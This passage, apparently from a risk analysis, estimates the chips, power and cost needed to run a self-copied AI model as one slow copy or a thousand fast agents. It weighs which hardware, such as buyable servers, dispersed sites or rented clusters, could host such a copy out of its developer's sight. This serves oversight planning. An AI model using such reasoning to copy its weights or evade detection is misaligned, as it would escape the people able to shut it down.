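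One slow copy is very different from a large number of fast ones. These calculations use K3 and the speeds and power figures for each machine given earlier:

| | Equipment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One slow copy, about 15 tokens per second | 16 DGX Sparks | 2 to 2.5 kW |
| One faster copy, 111 to 331 tokens per second | 8 B300s | 14 kW |
| 1,000 agents at 57 tokens per second each | 896 B300s in 112 servers | about 1.6 MW |
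| 1,000 agents at 1,000 tokens per second each | 354 Cerebras wafers | 15 to 16 MW |

The third row assumes nine agents per server, as in the coding sessions SemiAnalysis measured. Better software would reduce the number of servers. The last row assumes 190 long requests on each set of 59 wafers, at the speed Cerebras claims.

The large numbers support the reassuring reply. At $3 per GPU per hour, 896 B300s cost about $2,700 an hour, or more than $23 million a year. It would be hard to pay for that much equipment without anyone asking who is using it. The company that trained the model could also run far more copies, and a single copy that takes nearly an hour to finish a coding session would struggle to compete with them.

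However, a single copy may be enough to cause harm if the task doesn't depend on speed. Running 1,000 agents also doesn't require one large site. Copies of a model don't exchange intermediate results, so their servers can be in different buildings with ordinary connections. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling as smaller models catch up with older large ones, so a limit that holds for this year's best models may not hold for equally capable models a few years later.

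A copied model would still depend on a few large sites if it had to run very fast. The wafers and LPX racks that can generate 1,000 tokens per second are in data centers run by a small number of companies. Most of their customers choose a model from a list and pay for the text it produces. They can't load their own weights, so they couldn't use these machines to run a copied model.

An agent program is separate from the model it uses, though discussions of self-copying sometimes confuse the two. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an agent that runs its own weights needs suitable hardware, while one that calls a model over the internet can run on an ordinary laptop. Copying an agent that calls a model this way takes almost no equipment, but the model stays with the provider, which can cut off access. The number of chips matters only for an agent that has its own copy of the weights.

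A wider choice of chips therefore adds to the risk mainly through machines that people can buy or rent whole, such as AMD's eight-GPU servers, rented Ascend clusters and groups of office computers. TPUs and Trainium chips in their makers' data centers add less, because Google and Amazon control the hardware and see who uses it. Sales of these chips to other companies could change that somewhat, though the first buyers are mostly large organizations.

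A model that can write good kernels could in principle make more hardware usable by adapting itself to unfamiliar chips. Brown's weekend port suggests this could be quick, but Claude had Anthropic's source code, AMD hardware for testing and an expert who set the goal. A copy on its own would have at most some of these. It would also have little reason to port anything as long as the most common machines that can hold it are ordinary Nvidia servers, for which most of the software already exists.
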